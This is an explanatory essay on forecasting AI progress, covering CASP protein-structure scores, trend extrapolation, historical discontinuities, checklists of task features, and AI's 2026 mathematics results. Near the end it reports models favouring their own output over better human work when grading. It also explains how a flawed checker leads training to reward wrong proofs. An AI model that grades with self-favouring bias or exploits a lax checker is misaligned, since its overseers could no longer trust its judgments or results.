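| 2018 | over 10% above the old level | just under 60 | 70% |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 | – |

Contact precision is the share of a program's most confident contact predictions that are correct. For a chain of 100 amino acids, the assessors check the program's 20 most confident predictions among pairs at least 24 positions apart. Precision stayed at 20% or a little more for many years. It had roughly doubled by 2016, when statistical methods that separate direct from indirect links matured, and deep neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018.

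By 2016, the overall CASP score had been flat for fourteen years, but progress in contact prediction gave a reason to expect better structures soon. However, CASP publishes many measures, and after a breakthrough it is easy to find one that improved early.

The rounds are fairly comparable. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found very little difference in the average difficulty of hard targets across the three rounds up to 2018, and the 2020 targets were harder. The method of averaging scores matters more. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the test, averages the scores of the best models that any team submitted. Its figures for hard targets are therefore 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018.

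### An answer without a date

In 2007, during the standstill, a journal asked Dill and colleagues when the protein folding problem would be solved. They replied that the central problems of principle, and even key practical ones, had already been solved. In 2005, *Science* had listed protein folding among the 125 biggest unsolved questions.

As evidence on prediction, they cited public web servers, which could often get within 2 to 6 ångströms of the true structure for compact proteins of fewer than about 90 amino acids. They said the problem had looked impossible twenty years before. The remaining challenges they listed included predicting the structures of large proteins with several domains and of proteins that sit in cell membranes, and routinely getting errors below 3 ångströms.

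The list gives no date, so we can't score it as a forecast of one, but it is specific enough to check. AlphaFold 2's median error in 2020 was 1.6 ångströms, and three-quarters of its predictions were within 2.5, so the accuracy goal took another 13 years to reach. Large proteins took longer still. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, the best prediction for one large target with several domains came from AlphaFold 2 and scored only 24.

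Dill and colleagues' assessment also covered the two questions about how folding works, on which they had more progress to report. Even so, their confidence that no deep obstacle remained did not rule out the nine more years of flat scores that followed. They also discussed a conjecture that understanding how proteins fold might lead to fast prediction programs, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded without that understanding.

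### What AlQuraishi wrote down

The most useful dated forecast appeared in AlQuraishi's December 2018 blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He described his expectations again in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, but by then he knew the result, so the two accounts should be scored separately.

| Forecast | When he recorded it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If the trend continues, a mean GDT_TS of about 85 on hard targets in four years | December 2018 | Median of 87.0 in 2020, two years early |
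| The same score "conceivable" in about five years | May 2019 | Three or four years early |
| Median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 by 2022 | December 2020, as his reading of the 2018 post | 92.4 in 2020 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | December 2020 | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 |
| Above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s | December 2020; he says he never wrote it down before | Reached in 2020 |
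| Prediction from a single sequence, without relatives, could be 20 years away | December 2018 | AlphaFold 2 still used relatives |

AlQuraishi's written forecasts put the breakthrough two to four years too late. The forecast he later remembered making was off by most of a decade. His memory is probably honest, since it makes him look worse, and hindsight bias would have led him to remember a more accurate forecast.

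AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was also conditional. He wrote that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and he gave no probability that it would. Flat scores until 2022 would therefore not have proved him wrong. The journal version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), is even more cautious.

His clearest mistake was to underestimate DeepMind. He thought people had left the 2018 meeting a bit too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". He reasoned that its engineering might not bring the same gain again, but it went on to bring a bigger one.

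### The field and its best entrant

The forecast was good for every group except DeepMind. AlQuraishi judged in 2020 that the second-best group was about where he had expected the field to be. Similarly, in 2018 the second-placed team, led by Yang Zhang, improved on the previous round by almost exactly the recent average, while AlphaFold improved on it by about twice as much.

By 2020 AlphaFold's lead over other models had grown much larger. The first AlphaFold had made the best prediction for about a third of the targets, while AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 out of 97. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 when the next-best model scored below 60.

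The assessors saw the predictions without knowing who had made them. Lupas and colleagues report that in August 2020 one assessor said that one group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Their team had X-ray data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have copied the answer. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's models.

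A field's usual pace tends to change gradually because many groups read the same papers and adopt each other's methods. But the top score depends on one group, possibly one that has never entered before. This hardly mattered in CASP until 2018 because the leading teams were usually close together. After 2018, anyone forecasting when the best score would pass 85 had to guess about a single laboratory's progress.

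Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster gave DeepMind a 70% chance of falling back to the field's pace and a 30% chance of continuing to pull away, and that the chance of scoring above 85 on hard targets by 2020 was 1% in the first case and 25% in the second. The overall chance was then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 8%, nearly all of it from the second case. More data on the other 97 groups that entered in 2018 would barely have changed this estimate.

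### How far a trend can be extended

AlQuraishi extrapolated a trend, as most people do when they forecast technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts should be and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K:

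yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which contributes τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes τ²/m. K is an estimate as well, and allowing for this gives an expected squared error, in units of K², of

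(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices up to 2013, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For a forecast of the 2030 price, τ is 17, so the formula gives 32/30 × (17 + 8.8), or about 27.5. Multiplying the square root, 5.2, by K gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm of the price. The central forecast is that the price falls to 18% of its 2013 level, with a typical error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The typical error for a forecast one year ahead would be only about 17%.

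To test the formula, they made over 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the typical error for solar panels in 2030 to about 1.03, which leaves a 5% chance that they will cost more then than in 2013.

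This is a good result for such a simple model, though the test was slightly generous. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, which a forecaster at the start could not have known. Basing forecasts on the total amount produced, instead of on time, may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that, in the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

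The formula can't be applied to CASP because it needs more than three past changes, and the trend AlQuraishi extended had exactly three. The underlying model can still give odds. If the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016 is one unit, then by AlQuraishi's account the gains in 2016 and 2018 were each about 1.8 units, which leaves roughly 0.2 for 2014. The jump on hard targets in 2020 was about one and a half times the one in 2018, or about 2.7 units.

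From those three changes, the model gives a 16% chance of a gain at least that large in 2020. Adding five rounds of no progress from 2004 to 2012 lowers the chance to about 2%. Both figures are rough because they mix means with medians and treat rounds like years, but they come from scores that were public in 2018. They differ only in whether they include those five rounds, and a forecaster who thought contact prediction had permanently changed the field had a reason to leave them out.

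### A score that stops at 100

The same three-change calculation gives a 95% range that extends to about 120 for the best score on hard targets in 2020, but GDT_TS can't exceed 100. In practice the limit is lower, because laboratory structures also contain errors, and a prediction that scores above about 95 is as accurate as a measurement.

Costs don't have this problem, since a price can keep halving. One remedy for a bounded score s is to extend the trend in the odds, s/(100 − s), instead of the score itself. On hard targets, taking the 2018 figure as 59, the odds roughly doubled from 0.67 in 2016 to 1.4 in 2018, then more than quadrupled to 6.7 in 2020. The 2020 jump was one and a half times the size of the previous one in points, but twice the size in the logarithm of the odds. How far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of the trend therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which the biology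 doesn't determine.

The forecast also depends on which distances the score uses. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Suppose a prediction places 10% of its amino acids within 0.5 ångströms of the right position, 40% within 1, 60% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8. It scores 70 on GDT_TS but only 49 on GDT_HA. AlQuraishi noticed in 2018 that the field looked much further from a solution on the stricter score. Two people extrapolating from the same results could have disagreed by years about when the problem would be solved if they used different scores.

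He also expected the fine details to take years longer than the overall shape, but AlphaFold 2 got both right in the same round. Points on a bounded score don't all take the same amount of work, and the last ones don't have to be the slowest, though it is natural to assume that each remaining point near the top will be harder to gain.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

If AlphaFold 2 broke a trend, it helps to know how often trends break. The research group AI Impacts looked for historical cases, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) explains how it measured them. The size of a jump is the number of years it came ahead of the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

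In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a century. Many occurred in trends so noisy that the jump was not clearly unusual. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it.

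Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that several of these events involved a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the ships. Someone who had tracked the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen this, and Grace makes the same point about rockets and the intercontinental missile.

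Jumps were also much more common in features such as ship size (4.6 per trend) than in all other measures (0.7 per trend). One enthusiast with money can build an unusually large ship, but can't as easily make shipping cheaper. Other jumps followed new science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductors, which carry current without resistance, at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 they found one that worked at more than 90 degrees above it.

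Grace observed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds generally, AlphaFold's unusual gain in 2018 was a reason to expect more fast progress, whereas AlQuraishi expected some of it to fade. Grace published this in April 2020, seven months before AlphaFold 2's result, but called it a quick observation that needed checking.

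The survey can't give a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. About a third of those trends had a clear jump of over a century, and that share is at best an upper limit for other trends. Reputation is also a poor guide to where the jumps are. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a member of the AI Impacts project compared that post's list of technologies with the survey. The post rated nearly all of the eight technologies on both lists as plausible big jumps, but the data showed a jump for only three. The survey also found no jump of ten years or more in computer chess, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won its famous victory in 2012.

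By this method, AlphaFold 2 could be a large break from the trend or almost none, depending on the targets and the baseline. The best overall score rose by about 13 points in the 22 years to 2016, then by about 32 in the next four. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 55 years, so AlphaFold 1 and 2 together came about 50 years early. But on hard targets, if the baseline is the pace from 2016 to 2018, the 2020 result came only about one year early. Most of the break had happened by 2018 and was publicly visible then.

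### The four claims before the 2020 test

There was good evidence, with known dates, that the problem could be solved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, for single proteins with enough known relatives, the new methods "essentially solve" the prediction of the overall fold. Zhang and Skolnick had shown much earlier that suitable templates existed. There was less evidence that predictions could reach near-laboratory accuracy. In 2018, AlQuraishi doubted that there had been any detectable progress towards the one-ångström precision that drug designers need around a binding site. Yudkowsky's undated forecasts bear only on whether the problem could be solved.

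The method was also foreseeable by then, if described broadly as a deep neural network that takes alignments of related sequences as input. Several groups had used such networks in 2018 with similar success at predicting contacts. AlphaFold 2's particular design, a single network trained end to end from the alignment to the finished structure, was less foreseeable. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end network too, but in 2019 he presented the approach mainly as a way to do without alignments. DeepMind succeeded by combining end-to-end training with alignments.

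Written forecasts gave little support for a date of 2020. They pointed to somewhere between 2022 and 2024, and only if recent progress continued. DeepMind (2020) announced the result with a quotation saying that it had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". That may be right about what many people would have predicted, but the forecast AlQuraishi actually made had a horizon of four years.

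DeepMind was already the favourite to do it, but even a strong favourite can fail for reasons unrelated to ability, as the next round showed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 127 people together gave a 90% chance that an Alphabet company would win the general category in 2022 (*Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction*, 2021). None did, because DeepMind didn't enter. Other teams had built its software into their own programs, and their success rate on complexes of several proteins rose from 31% to 90%.

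## Which features of a task signal that AI will succeed

In March 2016, just after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, a film crew recorded Demis Hassabis telling a colleague, "we can solve protein folding" (Fortune, 2020). Hassabis named no date, but he was proved right more than four years later. He and others have since published lists of the features that make a problem suitable for AI. If the lists work, a forecaster could use them without knowing any laboratory's plans.

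### Three checklists

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published the oldest of the three in *Science* in December 2017, in *What can machine learning do? Workforce implications*. They wanted to know which parts of people's jobs a machine could learn. Their full rubric has 21 criteria, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell works. The article presents eight:

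| Criterion | Why it should help |
|---|---|
| 1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs. | A program can compare its output with the right one, as when it labels a photo "cat" or "not cat". |
| 2. Large digital datasets of matched inputs and outputs exist, or people can create them. | Each example rules out some wrong ways of getting from input to output. |
| 3. The goals and the measures of success are clear. | Training means moving towards a better score, so there has to be a score. |
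| 4. The task has no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense. | Errors build up. Fifty steps that are each 98% reliable all go right only 36% of the time. |
| 5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the answer. | A network's answer comes out of millions of numbers that people can't easily interpret. |
| 6. Some errors are acceptable, and nobody needs a provably correct or best possible answer. | What a network learns from examples is usually right, with no guarantee. |
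| 7. The pattern to be learned doesn't change quickly. | Old examples remain valid. |
| 8. The task needs no special dexterity or mobility. | Robots lag behind software, and physical practice is slow and expensive. |

The list reflects the state of machine learning when it was written. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), summarizing the article, notes that machine learning had been most successful with very large amounts of carefully labelled data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* describes a later version with 23 criteria, which the researchers used to score every task in a large database of American jobs.

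In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three features of a problem suited to AI: it involves searching a huge number of combinations, it has a clear objective to optimize, and it comes with plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) adds that DeepMind looks for problems whose solution would open up new branches of research, though that doesn't make success more likely.

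A learned model has most to add when the search space is too large for older programs that try every possibility. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and Hassabis puts the possible shapes of a typical protein at about 10³⁰⁰. Suppose a Go player has 250 legal moves each turn. Looking six moves ahead means considering 250⁶ sequences, or about 240 trillion. If a network trained on earlier games can narrow each turn to five plausible moves, only 15,625 sequences remain. The network learns from the data or simulator which moves are plausible, and the objective determines which of the remaining sequences is best.

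The AI researcher Jason Wei published the third list in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as sudoku. According to his "verifier's law", how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify the result. AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He breaks checkability into five properties:

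1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, rather than only passed or failed.

### How a check trains a model

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, explains the value of checks in terms of practice. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he says an AI can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get a reward for good ones. The usual method for this is reinforcement learning. A simple version for mathematics problems with known answers works like this:

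1. The model writes 16 attempts at one problem. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. Suppose four are correct, so the average reward is 0.25.
3. The program subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one.
4. It changes the model's weights in proportion to the sum, over all attempts, of (r − average) × ∇ log p. Here p is the probability that the model gave to that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Correct attempts become more likely and wrong ones less likely.
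5. It repeats this with thousands of other problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem, whereas in 2017 most successful systems needed an example of the right output for every input.

The procedure also shows why Wei's properties matter. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 25% chance of success, 99% of batches contain both successes and failures, compared with fewer than 2% when the chance is 0.1%. A graded score helps because it can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Wei points out that averaging a pass-or-fail test over many examples makes it graded. This works for measuring a model, but it doesn't help with a single problem the model has never solved.

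Errors in the check do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model gets one proof in a thousand right, and a checker accepts 1% of wrong proofs. About 91% of the accepted proofs will be wrong, so training will mostly reward wrong proofs that the checker accepts. Slow checks also limit how much a model can practice. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can invent in a moment but which takes years to test.

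Preparing an answer key or a set of software tests beforehand is another form of preprocessing that makes a task easier to check. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two cases. In the first, people can check solutions to the problem they want solved. In the second, they only have related problems with known answers, and the model trains on those. A forecaster needs to know which case applies, because in the second, success also depends on how well the training carries over to the new problem.

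### Go and protein structure

Only one of these lists was published before AlphaFold 2, and none before AlphaGo, so it is easy to fit them to the two successes. It is still worth asking what someone who had the list could have concluded at the time.

In 2015, Go met all three of Hassabis's conditions. The rules provided a perfect simulator, winning was a clear objective, and there were large archives of expert games. But the rules and the objective had been the same in 1975, when Go programs were terrible. By 2014, a neural network trained on expert games could guess the expert's next move 55% of the time. Meeting the conditions made Go a suitable problem for AI, and the network's partial success was the reason to expect a solution soon.

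Protein structure prediction is a fairer test of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list, which came out three years before AlphaFold 2's result. The input is a sequence and the output is a set of positions in space. CASP had a clear score, errors of an ångström or two were acceptable for many uses, and the physics doesn't change. Biologists also wanted the structures even without an explanation of how the chain folds. The second criterion, a large dataset, was doubtful because the Protein Data Bank had about 140,000 structures when image recognition systems were training on over a million labelled photographs. In the 2026 interview, Hassabis calls the archive "just about enough", but nobody had shown that in 2018. On balance, the list favoured protein structure prediction, although Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were thinking about jobs.

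Hassabis's conditions fit AlphaFold 2 less neatly than he suggests. AlphaFold 2 doesn't minimize free energy, which is his example of an objective in a natural system, and nobody could calculate a protein's free energy accurately enough to rely on it. DeepMind trained the network mainly to match measured structures. If matching measured answers counts as having an objective, his second condition is nearly the same as having data.

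By Wei's properties, a new protein prediction is slow to check, because measuring one structure can take years. Training didn't have to wait for new measurements, because the archive already held thousands. Protein prediction therefore fits Kim's second case, and it succeeded because new proteins resembled those in the archive.

Whether a problem has the right features also depends on how people have prepared it. King points out that humans normally choose a predictive model's problem, representation, training data and measure of success. Biologists had built up the protein archive and the CASP test over decades. A forecaster can date these steps, much as a historian can date the arrival of an engine light enough for flight.

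### The mathematics of 2026

AI solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics in 2026, although research mathematics looks unsuitable by the 2017 rubric. A proof is often a long chain of reasoning that draws on varied background knowledge, which fails criterion 4. It has to be correct, which fails criterion 6. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, so criterion 5 is doubtful.

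A reliable checker explains much of the mistake. Even when a task allows no errors in the final answer, a model can fail many times and still succeed if the checker rejects its wrong proofs. A model that gets one attempt in a thousand right has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 5,000 independent attempts. The rubric was also based on a single answer from a trained network. By 2025, models were writing out long arguments, looking for mistakes in them and trying again. One of Google's models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students.

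The first famous problem that AI succeeded on was about distances between points. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. A rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This number grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

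That exponent is so small that the factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. Drawing points and counting pairs would therefore hardly have led anyone to the answer. The proof is a long argument about infinitely many arrangements, which outside mathematicians checked by reading it. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. So the model had not practised on this conjecture with an automatic check, and must have carried over skills from other problems.

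Other features helped too. The proof uses tools that specialists in algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, already knew well, but nobody had expected them to matter for this question. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says AIs can work in difficult territory for longer than people can without being overwhelmed. A problem may suit AI if the pieces of the solution are already published but few people know all of them, or if most people have stopped looking because they think they know the answer. None of the three lists includes either condition.

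The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits Wei's list much better. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map can be reversed near any point where its Jacobian determinant is not zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed. The AI model Claude Fable helped to find a map of three variables whose determinant is always −2, but which sends three different points to the same place. A student can confirm both facts with a page or two of algebra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on 20 July. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, provides a computer-checked verification.

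Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts as many as 1,299 coefficients of the determinant that all had to vanish. A map of three variables consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients, so there were only 360 to adjust. Even if each could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and the search would miss this one, which has coefficients such as 7.

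Mathematicians later found a structure behind the counterexample. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors back together therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. This map can still be reversed locally, because a small change in the cubic moves the roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Tao shows how a suitable slice of the map gives the counterexample. Someone who began with this idea would have had far less to search. But although it was clear in advance that a counterexample would be quick to check, nobody could have known in June that such an idea existed.

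The open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. A simulation can't answer this, because no computer can follow a flow to infinite speed, but it can provide clues. In 2025 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a team that included DeepMind used neural networks to find likely blow-ups in simpler fluid equations. They could score each candidate by how nearly it satisfied the equations, which is the kind of graded signal on Wei's list.

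In September 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a blow-up can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of combined agent time. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that needs no outside force, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The dispute over credit also matters to a forecaster, because AI is more likely to solve a problem that human experts are already close to solving than the problem's formal features alone would suggest.

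Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge worked with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement needs its own check because a program could otherwise certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement, whereas two of the checking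 programs took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes to run.

At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis would have met every criterion on Wei's list except graded scoring. The main reason for doubt was not on the list. In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The best late evidence that AI would succeed was OpenAI's proof in October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Even that left a large gap. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the October result.

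Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, the hypothesis was also within reach of a person in 2026, and the case is weaker evidence that features specific to AI made the difference. Alpöge also guided Claude's choice of approach.

The automatic check covered only whether the theorem is true. Nobody has yet written a readable explanation of why it is true, and Alpöge admits in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that the code is messy and that much of it may be unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's fifth criterion therefore still partly applies, because mathematicians have to do much of the work beyond the part that AI supplied and a program could check.

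### Easy questions and open-ended research

Checkable answers don't guarantee that AI will do a task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people and have clear answers. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question.

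Some of that drop could come from random slips. A model that errs at random on 3% of tries would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. But the errors also had a pattern, since visual perception accounted for 73% of them. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. One likely cause is that a model first compresses an image into an internal form, and if this loses the detail that matters, more reasoning can't recover it.

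None of the lists predicts this failure, since questions about pictures can have agreed answers and instant checks, and there are billions of pictures to learn from. The failure is small in absolute terms, though, and the questions grew out of ones that some model had already got wrong, so they concentrate on known weaknesses. They also show why a high score on a task doesn't guarantee dependable performance. Hassabis similarly complains in his interview that models which solve Olympiad problems can still fail at elementary mathematics if someone rephrases the question.

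The lists predict results better for open-ended research, where they suggest that AI should struggle. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and published the results as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the answers by hand, and no model met the standard they expect of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, which consists largely of questions whose answers can be checked quickly. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

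On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Developers can have a model grade answers that no program can check, but a model that favours its own style is an unreliable grader, like the careless checker in the earlier example.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports shadow evaluations in which agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, and code gives quick feedback because it either runs or doesn't. The human researchers objected to the research built on that code, where no program could have detected that the agents were dropping a promising direction. With only two projects, this evidence is suggestive at best.

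"Hard to check" also covers several different situations, as *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues. One reader of that post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others. For example, testing whether a new training method works on a large model is expensive, but a company can pay for more tests. Money helps much less with judging whether a finding is important, because competent researchers disagree and the answer may take years to emerge.

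### Selection, reach and new methods

Hassabis drew his conditions partly from AlphaGo and AlphaFold, so both naturally fit. To know whether the conditions are informative, a forecaster also needs to examine problems that met them but where AI achieved little. The problem behind DM21, DeepMind's learned formula for quantum chemistry, had a huge space of possible formulas, a clear measure of error and plenty of calculated data, but few chemists use DM21.

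Wei's evidence has a similar problem. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from the solved benchmarks how much checkability helped.

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 is better evidence because it came after Wei's list. It is still hard to interpret, because AI companies put enormous effort into mathematics, partly because the results can be checked. History or law might also have advanced further if the companies had spent as much on them. This matters less to a forecaster than to a scientist, since features that attract money to a task are a reason to expect progress on it, whether or not they also make the task easier for AI.

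A task can also be out of reach even though its solutions are easy to check. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of encryption, where confirming the right key takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key of a 128-bit cipher. A nearly correct key is usually worthless, so wrong guesses don't guide the search toward the right one.

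Wei can reply that his law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. That rules out ciphers as counterexamples, but it also makes the law harder to refute, because if a checkable problem is still open in 2040, a defender can say that it wasn't solvable after all. His more specific prediction, that AI will solve solvable problems with all five properties within "the next few years", is better because it has a rough deadline.

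Erdős's other problems give a rough idea of how well ease of checking predicts that AI will succeed. In May 2026 a team at DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open ones, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. All 353 were stated in formal logic, so a computer could have checked any proof. A forecaster who used checkability alone could not have picked out the nine. Hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics have been solved since then, so the low rate was partly a matter of timing, but the problems had not become any easier to check.

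The same article suggests why that collection was still a good place for AI to start. The problems vary widely in difficulty, so a slightly better model can solve slightly more of them. A model learns most from problems it sometimes solves, and there are more of these when a hard problem has many easier relatives. A collection like this also lets outsiders watch the success rate rise. But the success rate shouldn't be the only evidence, because it can depend on small things unrelated to the task. Two young enthusiasts found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, and did better when they led it to believe the problem was easy.

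The remaining objection is that any list based on today's methods won't account for future methods. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, gives several examples. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well when success is measurable, reasoning that a programmer has to specify what to do in every situation. Deep learning removed the need for such rules. Later that decade, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write essays and draw pictures. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming and mathematics.

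Erdil finds the same assumption in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work that existing language models could affect and assumes that 23% of it would be worth automating, which is 4.6% of all work. Productivity gains of about 18% on that work would add roughly 0.8% in total. If new methods raised the share of work AI could affect from 20% to 60%, the result would triple.

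In fairness to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, they offered their rubric as a guide to the machine learning of 2017. Its record suggests which features remain useful signals as methods change. Labelled examples mattered because of how people trained networks then, and they matter less now. Clear feedback has mattered under every method so far, although the reasons have changed. Frey and Osborne were right to care about measurable success, which matters now because it provides a reward signal. A feature is therefore safer to rely on if it would help any learner, including a person.

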